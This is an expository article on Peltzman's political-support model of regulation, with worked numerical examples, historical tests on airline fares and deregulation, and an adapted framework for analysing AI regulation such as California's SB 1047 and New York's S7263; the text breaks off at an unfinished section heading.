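# Peltzman's political-support model of regulation and its use in AI policy

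## How the model works: a regulator who needs both producers and consumers

The political-support model of regulation is an economic theory of why governments regulate industries as they do. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman (1976) described the regulator as a vote-seeking politician who divides the gains from regulation between an industry's firms and their customers. "Regulator" here means anyone who controls a rule and depends on political support, whether a legislator or an official who answers to one. Firms reward the regulator for higher profits, customers reward the regulator for lower prices, and the regulator looks for the mix that wins the most support.

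The model belongs to public choice, which studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. Within that field, it is part of the economic theory of regulation. Peltzman (1989) dated that theory from a 1971 article by George Stigler, and counted his own 1976 paper and a 1983 article by Gary Becker as the main theoretical developments since. Writers on AI policy now cite the model when arguing about whether AI companies will shape the rules that bind them.

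### Stigler's claim and the logic behind it

Until about 1960, most economists who wrote on regulation assumed that it served the public by correcting market failures, above all by holding down the prices of natural monopolies such as electricity companies. Hardly anyone had tested this assumption when, in 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity rates in American states with and without regulation in the early 1920s. They reported a statistically weak difference of under 5 percent. Peltzman pointed out in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a coding mistake had hidden a much larger estimate, a price cut of about 25 percent. But by the time the correction came, other economists had measured the effects of regulation elsewhere and repeatedly found, especially in transport, that it raised prices and protected sellers.

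In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Later writers called this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry against the public interest. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. He argued that refiners didn't ask for the cash because they would have had to share it with every new firm that entered refining to collect the subsidy.

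Stigler conceded that an informed public would vote such a scheme down. As Peltzman retold it in ProMarket (2021), Stigler used two older ideas to explain why the scheme survives. Anthony Downs had argued that voters are rationally ignorant: a buyer who loses a few dollars a year to a quota has no good reason to spend an evening learning about it, while a refiner with millions at stake does. Mancur Olson had argued that even people who know their interests may fail to act together on them.

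Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) begins with the free-rider problem. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each member would rather let others pay. A small group can still overcome this problem. Write V for the gain to the whole group, C for the cost of winning it and F for the fraction of V that one member receives. That member will pay for the whole campaign if F is greater than C/V. Suppose a price floor is worth $100 million to an industry and takes a $5 million campaign to win. C/V is 0.05, so any firm that receives more than 5% of the gain profits even if it pays for everything. Now suppose the floor costs 50 million buyers $3 each. Together they lose $150 million, more than the industry gains, but no single buyer would spend more than $3 to stop it.

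Olson argued that single industries organise easily because they contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, for example, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large group with the same free-rider problem as any other, and Olson observed that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. His argument therefore supports the capture theory more strongly on narrow questions, where one industry is the only organised party, than on questions that divide a country.

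Group size does not decide the outcome by itself either. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) modelled groups that compete for a prize, with the marginal cost of effort rising as a member contributes more. If that cost rises at least in proportion to effort, the larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must divide the prize among themselves. The marginal cost of giving time rises this way because hours in the day are limited. The marginal cost of giving money does so less often, at least for the rich. A small group's advantage is therefore most secure when groups compete with money, and a large group of consumers with time to give may have more influence than Olson allowed.

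Stigler combined these ideas with a market for political favours, in which a party needs votes and resources, and an industry that wants regulation must supply both. For evidence, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in the long hauls that trucks could not yet compete for, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. A parallel study of occupational licensing gave much weaker results, with over half the estimates statistically insignificant. The truck study is odd evidence for capture by the regulated industry, because farmers, railways and a public worried about its highways all seem to have influenced the limits.

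### Peltzman's objection and his first model

In Stigler's theory, buyers and sellers bid for the regulator's power and the highest bidder wins. Randall Kroszner, in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, gave an example that this version could not explain. Rules made electric utilities charge a customer 500 miles from the grid the same rate as one beside it, and it is hard to see what the utilities gained. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, raised a similar difficulty about railways. American regulators made them keep capacity they did not need, which benefited a few shippers at great cost to the railways' owners. We would not expect this from a regulator managing a cartel.

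Stigler knew that politics cost an industry something. He noted that the oil quotas favoured small refiners, who got 11.4 percent of their daily input against 3.8 percent for the largest, and that powerful outsiders gain a place in an industry's councils. But he treated these as details. Peltzman thought they had large consequences, and he began by writing Stigler's argument as a formula:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

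M is the regulator's net support, in votes. N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number in the group that gains from the regulation. The letter f stands for the net probability that a member of this group supports the regulator, and h for the net probability that anyone outside it opposes the regulator. In a made-up example with 1,000 voters, 100 of them winners, f is 0.8 and h is 0.05. The regulator gains 80 votes and loses 45, for a net gain of 35. If a bigger transfer raises h to 0.1 and leaves f unchanged, the regulator loses 90 votes, for a net loss of 10. Even a low probability of opposition matters here because it applies to 900 of the 1,000 voters.

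The probability f depends on the gain per winner, which is

g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

where T is the total transfer from losers to winners, K is what the winners spend on campaigns and lobbying to soften the opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising a group of size n. On the other side, h rises with the burden on each loser and falls with K. The regulator chooses how many people to favour, how much to transfer to them and how much to ask them to spend on calming everyone else.

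The winners therefore get less than a private cartel could take. A cartel with no political worries raises its price until a further increase would add nothing to profit. Just short of that point, another increase adds almost nothing to profit, so it wins almost no extra support from producers, but it still hurts every buyer and adds to opposition. A regulator who counts votes must stop at a lower price. The winners also have to pay K and C(n) out of this smaller gain.

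The same arithmetic explains why a regulator lets some of the losing side join the winners. Moving one person from the losers to the winners removes a possible opponent and adds a possible supporter, which raises M by f + h. But more people then share the transfer and fewer pay for it. When h is low, the regulator does best to tax most people and favour a few, as Stigler supposed. Peltzman showed that when opposition becomes more effective, the regulator allows more people to escape the tax. Among those who still pay, the regulator equalizes the votes lost per extra dollar taken from each group. If taking one more dollar from rural customers would lose more votes than taking it from city customers, the regulator shifts part of the burden to the city. The resulting coalition is built mostly around one economic interest but includes some members of the other side.

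In Peltzman's model, higher organising costs have an ambiguous effect on the size of the winning group, whereas Stigler had argued that they keep it small. The effect is ambiguous because higher costs also lead the winners to spend less on persuasion, which pushes towards a larger group.

### The general model

Peltzman then dropped the head-count and let support depend directly on what each side gets. The regulator's problem is to

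maximise M(p, π), subject to π = f(p, c)

M is now the political-support function, which gives the net votes that come with a price p and an industry profit π. The constraint is the profit function, which gives the profit a price yields when production costs are c. Peltzman labels this function f, which no longer refers to a probability. As price rises from the competitive level, profit increases at a slowing rate and peaks at the monopoly price. The regulator can therefore choose any price but cannot choose profit separately.

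A regulator gains support as the industry's profit rises and loses it as the price rises. Peltzman assumed diminishing returns on both sides, so each further dollar of profit or cut in price adds less support than the last. He ruled out envy, so neither side's vote depends on how the other is doing. He also assumed that the state is strong enough either to force the industry to compete or to raise the price until nobody buys its product, and that enough rivals want the job to punish a regulator who wastes votes.

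At the best price, the following condition holds:

−(∂M/∂p) / (∂f/∂p) = ∂M/∂π

The left-hand side is the support that consumers would give for a price cut that costs the industry one dollar. The right-hand side is the support that producers would give for one more dollar of profit. The regulator gains support by raising the price when the right-hand side is larger and by lowering it when the left-hand side is larger. When the two sides are equal, changing the price would gain no more support.

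Peltzman drew this as a diagram with price along the bottom and profit up the side. Profit first rises with price and then falls, so the profit curve is shaped like a hill. He added a family of curves, each joining the combinations of price and profit that give the regulator the same support. These curves slope upwards because a higher price loses votes, which the regulator must make up for by giving producers more profit. Support increases towards the top left, where prices are low and profits high. The regulator wants the highest support curve that still touches the hill. The two touch at a single point on the rising slope, where the price is above the competitive level but below the level that maximises profit.

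The profit hill is flat at its top, where the price is at the monopoly level, so a small price cut there costs the industry almost nothing while consumers still notice it. The regulator will therefore choose pure producer protection, with the price at the monopoly level, only if higher prices provoke no opposition at the margin, in which case the support curves are flat. This is true regardless of which group is more powerful. Pure consumer protection makes sense only if extra profit wins no support. In all other cases, the regulator gives both groups some protection, though the division may be very lopsided.

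### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative figures and not Peltzman's, buyers demand Q = 100 − p units at price p, each unit costs 20 to make, and support is M = √π + √S. Here π is producers' profit and S is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, which equals (100 − p)²/2 with this demand. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of profit or surplus adds less support than the one before.

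| Outcome | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Vote-seeking regulator, consumers' weight doubled | 27.3 | 533 | 2,640 |
| Vote-seeking regulator | 36.9 | 1,067 | 1,990 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |

If the regulator cuts the monopoly price by 1, profit falls from 1,600 to 1,599 and consumer surplus rises from 800 to 840.5. Producer support falls by about 0.01 and consumer support rises by about 0.71, so the regulator makes the cut and keeps lowering the price. At the competitive price, the regulator gains support by raising the price instead. An increase of 1 raises profit from 0 to 79 and producer support by 8.9, while consumer support falls by the same 0.71.

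The two pressures balance at a price of about 36.9. A further cut of 1 would still gain 0.71 in support from consumers, but it would reduce profit at a rate of about 46. Each unit of profit is worth 0.0153 in support, so the cut would also lose about 0.71 in support from producers. Total support is 77.3, compared with 68.3 under monopoly and 56.6 under competition. The industry keeps two-thirds of what a monopoly would earn, which a critic could fairly call generous, and buyers still have more than twice the surplus they would have under monopoly.

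Doubling the weight on consumers, so that M = √π + 2√S, lowers the price to about 27.3 and cuts profit in half, to 533. For any weight k on consumers, profit is 3,200/(2 + k²). It equals the monopoly figure only when k is zero and approaches zero only as k grows without limit. The exact numbers would change if M used a function other than square roots.

### Who is strong

The example takes the weight k as given, and Peltzman treated political power the same way throughout. He compared it to taste in the theory of consumer choice. Economists seldom try to explain why someone likes coffee; they take the liking as fixed and ask how purchases change when the price of coffee or the buyer's income changes. Peltzman proposed taking each group's strength as fixed and asking how the regulator responds when costs or demand change. He acknowledged that the model can therefore show that groups will share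 the benefits of regulation and how their shares will change, but not which group is strong.

Peltzman's model still relies on some judgement about power. Stigler pointed out to him that the choice of groups already involves one, because the model places the regulator between electricity producers and their customers rather than between electricity producers and peanut vendors. Peltzman accepted the point in a footnote. He added that most of his results assume that a regulator with more to hand out will give more to both sides, which is also an assumption about power.

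Others have since tried to explain part of what Peltzman took as given. Chang, Kayser and colleagues (2012), in *Electoral Systems and Consumer Power*, gave the support function a specific form and used it to study how the responsiveness of elections affects the outcome. Work of this kind would have to supply k in the example above. Without evidence from outside the model about voters, lobbies and elections, nobody can say whether the price will be 27 or 37.

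## Deriving predictions and checking them against the record

Peltzman held political strength fixed, so he derived his predictions by changing a cost or demand condition and finding the price at which the regulator again has nothing to gain from changing it. Economists call this method comparative statics. The example from the last section shows how it works, with demand of 100 − p, a unit cost of 20 and M = √π + √S.

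Suppose the industry must now pay a fixed cost of 400, whatever its output. A monopolist would keep the price at 60, because that price still earns the most, and profit would fall by the full 400. If the regulator kept the old political price of 36.9, profit would fall from 1,067 to 667. Producers would then give more support for each extra unit of profit (0.0194 instead of 0.0153), while consumers' response to a price cut would stay the same. The regulator therefore raises the price to 40, where profit is 800, a fall of 267, and consumer surplus drops from 1,990 to 1,800. Both sides get less because the regulator has less to share out, which is called the political wealth effect.

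Changes in unit cost or demand also alter the price that makes the most money, which Peltzman called the substitution effect.

| Condition | Monopoly price | Political price | Profit at the political price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 60 | 36.9 | 1,067 |
| Fixed cost of 400 | 60 | 40.0 | 800 |
| Unit cost cut from 20 to 10 | 55 | 29.0 | 1,350 |
| Demand intercept raised from 100 to 120 | 70 | 41.1 | 1,667 |

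When unit cost falls by 10, both effects push the price down, so the political price falls by 7.9 while the monopoly price falls by 5. When demand grows, the effects oppose each other. The monopoly price rises by 10, but the political price rises by only 4.2 because the regulator uses part of the new surplus to keep customers happy. Regulation therefore amplifies price changes caused by costs and dampens those caused by demand.

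That comparison is with a monopolist. Competitive firms with constant costs would pass on the whole cost cut of 10 and would not raise the price when demand grew. Testing the prediction therefore requires knowing how the industry would behave without regulation. Demand growth may also change how much support a price cut wins, but Peltzman could not say in which direction. He called his results on price adjustment "more a working hypothesis than an a priori conclusion".

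### What the model predicts

In a slump, regulated prices should move closer to the level the industry would choose. If the demand intercept falls from 100 to 80, the monopoly price drops to 50 and the political price to 32.7, so the gap between them narrows from 23.1 to 17.3. In a boom, the gap widens. Peltzman concluded that regulators lean towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in expansions. He thought this explained why the United States, despite its antitrust laws, passed laws in the 1930s that sheltered sellers from competition. This tilt affects prices but not necessarily profits. In the square-root example, the industry keeps two-thirds of monopoly profit in every row of the table.

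Growing industries should attract regulation, because a larger surplus gives a politician more to hand out. In the base example, regulating the competitive industry raises support by 20.7. After demand grows to an intercept of 120, regulating it raises support by 25.9. Peltzman noted that new regulation had often arrived when an industry was expanding fast or becoming more productive, as with electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He offered the list as suggestive and asked for a systematic test.

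Market structure matters for the same reason. A regulator who cuts a monopoly's price from 60 to 36.9 gains 9.0 in support. An oligopoly (an industry of a few large firms) might already charge 45, and cutting that to 36.9 gains only 1.3. Monopolies and highly competitive industries should therefore attract more regulation than oligopolies, which fall between the two. This would explain why American governments regulated both railways and barbers, though Peltzman admitted that it does not explain why they left so many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated.

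Cross-subsidy, in which some customers help pay for serving others, follows from the same reasoning. Suppose there are two groups of customers, each with demand of 100 − p and a unit cost of 20, and let M be √π + √S₁ + √S₂, where π is total profit and S₁ and S₂ are the two groups' surpluses. The regulator sets both groups' prices at 31.7. If the cost of serving the second group rises to 40, a monopolist would raise that group's price by 10 and leave the other alone. The regulator raises the second group's price to 45 and the first group's to 35, although the cost of serving the first group has not changed. The customers who are cheaper to serve now pay 75 percent above cost, and the others pay 12.5 percent above cost. Peltzman interpreted the similar electricity rates paid by rural and urban customers as this kind of cross-subsidy. Cross-subsidy also gives a regulator a reason to keep out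 new firms that would serve only the cheaper customers, whether or not the established firms ask for protection.

Peltzman also expected regulation to lower the risk of owning a firm, since customers absorb part of any shock. He compared share prices before and after regulation began. The volatility of railway shares, relative to industrial shares, fell from 1.16 to 0.85, and the sensitivity of utility shares to the market fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Neither change was statistically significant, and airlines, which regulators controlled closely, had some of the riskiest shares. The theoretical case is also weaker than it looks, because investors care about percentage changes, and in the example the fixed cost of 400 takes a quarter of profit under both the regulator and monopoly.

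Regulation should favour producers more when demand responds little to price, because a price rise then brings in more profit. Farm price supports fit this prediction. The cartels that regulators ran in airlines, trucking and taxis fit the model badly, because constant or falling unit costs in those industries should have moved regulation in consumers' favour. Peltzman called these cases "obviously troublesome".

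### The airline-fare test

The 1976 paper contained little testing, by Peltzman's account. Its most careful test concerned air fares between American states, which the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) then controlled. Some of a flight's costs are the same however far it goes, so the cost per mile falls with distance. If the CAB spread costs across customers to win support, long-haul passengers should have paid a higher markup over cost than short-haul passengers.

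A cartel might have set similar fares, because short-haul passengers could drive or take a train instead. To distinguish the two explanations, Peltzman used the economist R. Gronau's estimate that airlines faced little competition from other forms of transport beyond about 600 miles. A cartel's markup should rise with distance up to that point and then level off, while a support-seeking regulator's markup should keep rising.

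The cost figures came from the economist Theodore Keeler. In *Airline Regulation and Market Performance* (1972), he estimated what fares would have been without regulation and found that actual fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent higher, with the markup tending to grow with distance. Peltzman took the ratio of fare to marginal cost for standard coach service on 29 city pairs and related its logarithm to the logarithm of distance, with one coefficient for routes under 600 miles and another for longer ones.

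In the working-paper version, both coefficients are 0.17 and statistically significant. Doubling the distance therefore raised the ratio of fare to cost by about 12 percent on both long and short routes. It also cut the cost per mile by about 16 percent, and the CAB passed on only about a third of that saving. The result is evidence against a simple cartel, but it is weaker evidence that the board was seeking votes, since setting fares by a mileage formula for convenience could have produced the same slope. These findings also depend on Keeler's cost estimates, though the GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed his study in 1977 and found its methods generally valid.

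When Peltzman repeated the test with Keeler's updated figures for 1974, the pattern had disappeared. Both coefficients were about −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The technology had hardly changed, and cost per mile still fell with distance. But between 1968 and 1975 the CAB had let fares on the shortest routes more than double while those on the longest rose by less than 30 percent, so fares now followed costs. Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model offered any insight into this change. He suggested only that the CAB had thrown away political support, which might help to explain why Congress and the White House were now trying to reduce its powers.

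The change had begun earlier. Keeler's rough update to 1972 found a weaker link between markup and distance. *Economic Regulation* (Joskow, Noll and colleagues, 1994) describes a CAB inquiry in the early 1970s that tried to bring fares closer to costs, with economic analysis playing a significant part. It cites a study by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who thought the board was partly answering criticism from economists. If they are right, the test failed because the model leaves out the influence of such criticism.

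### Why regulators gave up their powers

Over the next decade, American governments deregulated much of transport, finance and energy. This was awkward for a theory in which politicians and organised groups use regulation for their own benefit, because it was unclear why they would give it up.

Gary Becker's 1983 article, summarised in Baily (1989), *Summary of the Papers*, offered one answer by focusing on deadweight loss, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains. In the base example, raising the price from 20 to 21 gives producers 79 and costs consumers 79.5, so almost nothing is wasted. Raising it from 37 to 38 gives producers 45 and costs consumers 62.5, and raising it from 59 to 60 gives producers 1 and costs consumers 40.5. As waste grows, the winners have less reason to press for each further transfer and the losers have more reason to resist it, which limits how inefficient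 regulation can become.

Peltzman's model already included the waste, in the flattening of the profit curve, but Becker used it to predict more about where regulation would appear and when it would end. A rule that corrects a market failure creates less waste, or even a net gain, so it meets less resistance. A rule that grows more wasteful as technology or demand changes loses support, even if no group has become stronger. Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, similarly added market failure to Peltzman's model and found that a support-seeking regulator could then choose efficient policies, such as regulating railways while they had economies of scale and withdrawing once growth in demand had used those up.

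In his 1989 review, Peltzman asked whether deregulation had come where the economic theory of regulation would predict it, in industries where the gains from regulation had shrunk. Baily reported the verdicts:

| Industry | What happened before deregulation | Peltzman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Competition from trucks ate away the gains; bankruptcies followed in the early 1970s | Fits |
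| Trucking | Union drivers earned a premium of over 30 percent, and it was growing | Does not fit |
| Airlines | Costly competition in service used up the gains | Fits |
| Long-distance telephone | Microwave links ended the need for a single network | Public-interest theory fits better |
| Stockbroking | Big investors traded outside the exchange or extracted extra services | Fits |
| Banking | Savers left when market interest rates rose far above the regulated ones | Fits |
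| Oil | The jump in world prices in the 1970s gave domestic producers a windfall | Consistent |

Oil fits the model's comparative statics most closely. Before the 1970s, quotas on output and imports kept American oil prices up. When OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised world prices, domestic producers stood to gain a great deal, and the government responded with price ceilings and later a windfall tax. Producers still ended up richer than before but had to share the windfall with consumers.

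Whether the airline case supports Peltzman's model depends on whose gains one counts. Until the late 1960s, regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the airlines and their employees. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and the average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Peltzman judged that by 1978 the companies no longer had a stake in regulation, even if their unions still did.

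Michael Levine and Roger Noll, the review's two discussants, disagreed. According to Baily, they argued that the gains from regulation were rising in both airlines and telecommunications when deregulation came, and that railways had been losing money for years before they were deregulated. The railway objection concerns timing. If losses cause deregulation, the theory should specify how long they must last. The airline objection is more damaging because it contradicts the main fact behind Peltzman's verdict. Joskow and colleagues added that the airline and trucking industries and their unions opposed deregulation, which would be odd if the companies no longer benefited from the rules. A later account, *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, credits the theory with explaining rail and air cargo, where the companies wanted deregulation, but not passenger airlines or trucking. The record therefore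 supports the theory less than a count of Peltzman's verdicts would suggest, and all sides agree that trucking counts against it.

In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Peltzman recalled working on a White House committee in 1970 and 1971 that wanted more competition among railways and truckers. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain did little. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that its plan would frighten his members, and the White House dropped it. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted every item on the committee's agenda. Peltzman attributed the reversal to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the cost of rescuing bankrupt railways, which had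 reached billions of dollars. His explanation fits the method of holding power fixed and changing conditions, but nobody used the model to predict the reversal.

### Criticisms of the theory

A common criticism is that agencies are not legislatures. Officials at the CAB were not elected, so it is not obvious why they would care about votes. Peltzman's answer was that voters judge elected politicians partly by what their appointees do, so politicians have a reason to choose and control those appointees. That may hold over the long run, but it leaves officials a good deal of freedom. Joskow and colleagues pointed out that the CAB began reforming early in the 1970s, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucks, kept detailed control until nearly the end of the decade, even though both answered to the same Congress. Joskow and colleagues called the difference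 a mystery, and Peltzman had puzzled over the two agencies' behaviour in a footnote to his paper.

Committees may explain part of the delay in changing a law. As Joskow and colleagues described, a bill in Congress normally needs the approval of a specialised committee, so a group with friends there can block a change that most members would accept. The outcome then depends on the support of a few legislators, and a function built from votes across the whole electorate would predict the wrong outcome.

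Other critics argue that ideas and ideology matter as well as interests. *What caused airline deregulation* quotes Derthick and Quirk as saying that they would not have written their study if they had thought economic events mainly explained deregulation. Joskow and colleagues doubted the simplest ideological explanation, that voters turned against government and elected Ronald Reagan, because many of the reforms began under Jimmy Carter, and Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, led the attack on airline regulation. Joskow and colleagues found the role of research harder to dismiss. Economists had shown that transport regulation was wasteful, and some of them later ran the agencies. But the main critical studies of trucks, railways and airlines appeared between 1959 and 1962, more than fifteen years before substantial deregulation, so research alone cannot explain the timing.

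The model can accommodate ideas if voters oppose a transfer only when they know about it, because research and hearings that expose a large cost will then increase opposition. Keeler credited Levine with a similar argument that private interests win when the public loses little, but that politicians have a reason to correct a large loss once people discover it. However, M then no longer stays fixed, and the analyst has to measure what voters know as well as what they stand to lose.

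Another problem is that industries often fight regulation when it first appears. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's concession that industries invariably resisted the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. Their resistance is stronger evidence against Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation than against Peltzman's model. A monopolist loses a third of its profit when a regulator cuts its price from 60 to 36.9, so it will object. Resistance from competitive industries is harder to explain, because in the model a regulator would raise their prices, which they should welcome. In the essay that Lancieri and colleagues published, Peltzman wrote that economists still lacked a good explanation of how regulation begins and ends, and that the theory was better at explaining how agencies behave once they exist.

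The most serious criticism is that a flexible support function can fit almost any outcome after the fact. In the base example, a price of 50 fits a consumer weight k of about 0.37, and a price of 25 fits a k of about 2.6. Some k fits any price between the competitive and monopoly levels, so observing a single price cannot refute the model. Keeler acknowledged that his own version might explain anything after the fact, and noted that Joskow and Noll had made this complaint about the Chicago theories in 1981. Peltzman raised a related worry that year, writing that "conjuring up rationales for regulation is too easy a sport" and urging economists to measure how large the supposed effects were.

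An analyst can answer this objection by fixing k before looking at the outcome and predicting a change in price. If k is 1 and unit cost falls from 20 to 10, the political price must fall by 7.9. For any positive k, it must fall by more than 5, which is how much a monopolist's price would fall. The 1974 fares show that predictions of this kind can fail. An analyst who explained those fares by a change in the CAB's support function would need separate evidence of that change, such as new members, new voters or a new lobby, because otherwise the explanation would only restate the result.

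## Setting the model up for an AI rule

In Peltzman's model, the regulator sets a price. Most AI rules set something else, so an analyst has to adapt the model before using it. The work takes five steps, and the analyst should finish the first four before looking at what the government decided, because it is easy to choose political weights that fit a known result.

### The five steps

The first step is to name the decision-maker and the support that this person or body needs. A legislator needs votes and donations, a governor needs to win a whole state, and an agency head needs legislators who will protect the agency's budget. A common mistake is to treat a government as a single regulator. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Unions, actors and scientists urged Governor Gavin Newsom to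 sign it, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece that favoured the bill. Technology companies opposed it, and he vetoed it. A single prediction about "California" would have been wrong about either the legislature or the governor.

The next step is to choose the variable that the decision-maker sets. It may be stringency (how much the rule demands of developers), a licence, liability for harm, or a limit on who can enter the market. A higher price helps producers, while greater stringency usually costs them money, so the sign of each prediction depends on the variable. The usual mistake is to measure different kinds of duty on one scale. For example, a New York bill, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional may give. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability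 for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that it covers companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot but exempts developers that only license the underlying technology to them. A single number for stringency would hide this difference. The bill had not passed when the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

The next step is to list the groups with something at stake and estimate what each would gain or lose. Analysts tend to list only AI companies and their customers, leaving out people who might be harmed by others' use of AI and workers whose jobs AI might replace. They also sometimes record a group's public position instead of its stake. For example, a developer may call for a licence requirement because it expects the requirement to keep out competitors.

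The fourth step is to estimate how readily each group turns its stake into political support. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of votes in its firms and supply chain, the public's sympathy for its message, its money, and the location of its votes under the electoral system. Market value is a poor measure of this power, because a company worth a trillion dollars with 5,000 employees in one safe district has plenty of money but very few useful votes. Olson's free-rider problem weakens the public's side.

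The last step is to change one condition and predict which way the rule will move. The condition might be a cheaper method of testing models, a fall in AI companies' profits, or new evidence of danger. The estimates can usually support only a prediction of direction. This step is difficult because real events tend to change several conditions at once. A serious accident may show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, make voters pay more attention to a danger they already knew about, and lead firms to lobby harder. The analyst needs to treat these as separate changes.

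### An illustration with invented numbers

Let stringency s run from 0, which means no rule, to 1, which means a rule so heavy that the industry keeps nothing. Industry wealth is 100(1 − s) and public protection is 100s. Support is

M = a√(industry wealth) + b√(public protection)

where a is the industry's political weight and b is the public's. Raising s slightly gains support from the public in proportion to b/√s and loses support from the industry in proportion to a/√(1 − s). The regulator does best where the two are equal, which gives

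s = b² / (a² + b²)

If a is 2 and b is 1, stringency is 1/5, or 0.2. The regulator gets 22.4 units of support, compared with 20 from no rule and 10 from the heaviest rule. If an incident then doubles b to 2, stringency rises to 4/8, or 0.5, and industry wealth falls from 80 to 50.

Doubling b means voters respond twice as strongly to the same protection. This is a change in political strength, which Peltzman held fixed. The incident might instead reveal that the rule prevents four times as much harm as anyone had thought, so that protection is 400s while b stays at 1. Stringency again rises to 0.5. Nobody could tell from the new rule alone which had happened, though opinion polls and risk estimates from before and after the incident might help.

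The square roots also make the first bit of protection so valuable that the best s is never exactly zero. This result is an artifact of the chosen functions, and many governments have no AI rule of the kind in question. The model can allow for having no rule if passing any law carries a fixed loss of political support. If that loss is 5 units, the regulator does nothing before the incident, because the best rule would gain only 2.4. After the incident the best rule gains 8.3, so the regulator goes straight from no rule to a stringency of 0.5.

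### Where AI differs from price regulation

Electricity customers see the price on every bill, but much of the harm that AI rules are meant to prevent would fall on people who never bought the product, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks. Most of them cannot know in advance that they will be harmed, so their support for a rule depends on what they have heard about the risk, and b is likely to be low in quiet periods and to jump after an incident.

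The industry also has several parts with different interests. Frontier developers build the most capable models. Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter it. Deployers build products on models that others have made. Suppose a rule requires an audit that costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on the audit, while one with $10 million would spend half. Some developers can't meet certain duties however much they spend. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and cannot guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone with the weights can remove them. A duty that is light for one developer may amount to a ban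 for another, so each part of the industry needs its own term in M.

Users may join the industry in opposing a safety rule because, unlike a price cut, it can make a product more expensive or less useful. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) describes how a firm could bring users to its side without lobbying or donations. The firm makes an irreversible commitment to a technology, and voters then decide whether to regulate it.

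Suppose the rule would spare every voter $10 of harm. If complying would raise the product's price by $6, everyone is better off with the rule. But the firm may have chosen a technology for which complying would raise the price by $15. Anyone who values the product at least $10 above its price then prefers no rule. If at least half of the voters are such people, the rule fails. Passing the rule in advance doesn't help, because the same voters would repeal it.

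For this to work, the firm must be able to pass its costs on to customers, have a large enough market share, and earn enough profit to choose a technology for political reasons. Gratton and Lee give the example of Uber, which built a large base of riders and then relied on them to resist restrictions. They mention AI only briefly, as a case where regulation has mostly followed the technology. How far their argument applies to AI depends on how competitive the market is, since a developer that deliberately chose a technology costly to regulate could lose customers to a rival that had not.

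Gratton and Lee place Peltzman among the economists who explained how firms buy influence. His model also includes consumers who vote according to how a rule affects them, so it can accommodate Gratton and Lee's point if users' losses are counted alongside firms' losses. If users' support raises the industry's weight from 2 to 3 in the example, stringency falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Safety advocates and established firms may also want the same rule. Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* named this pattern after two groups that supported laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists objected to drinking, and bootleggers wanted less competition for their illegal liquor. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger,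 and Voters* points out that his article leaves out voters. Peltzman's first model suggests where they fit. The winners in that model must spend money to soften opposition, and the Baptists soften it for the bootleggers at no charge.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. It casts safety advocates as sincere Baptists and large AI developers as bootleggers who would gain from compliance costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. It proposes private governance as a remedy, with insurers and standards bodies competing to set rules. Its evidence is mostly about motive. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technical frontier, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, so the leaders have good reason to want fewer competitors, but this does not show that they supported any particular rule. A rule that prevents accidents benefits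 the public even if it also hurts small firms, so R Street goes too far in arguing that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly. An analyst should estimate the two effects separately. If R Street is right, the strongest opposition should come from small and open-weight developers.

### Whether growth strengthens the public or the industry

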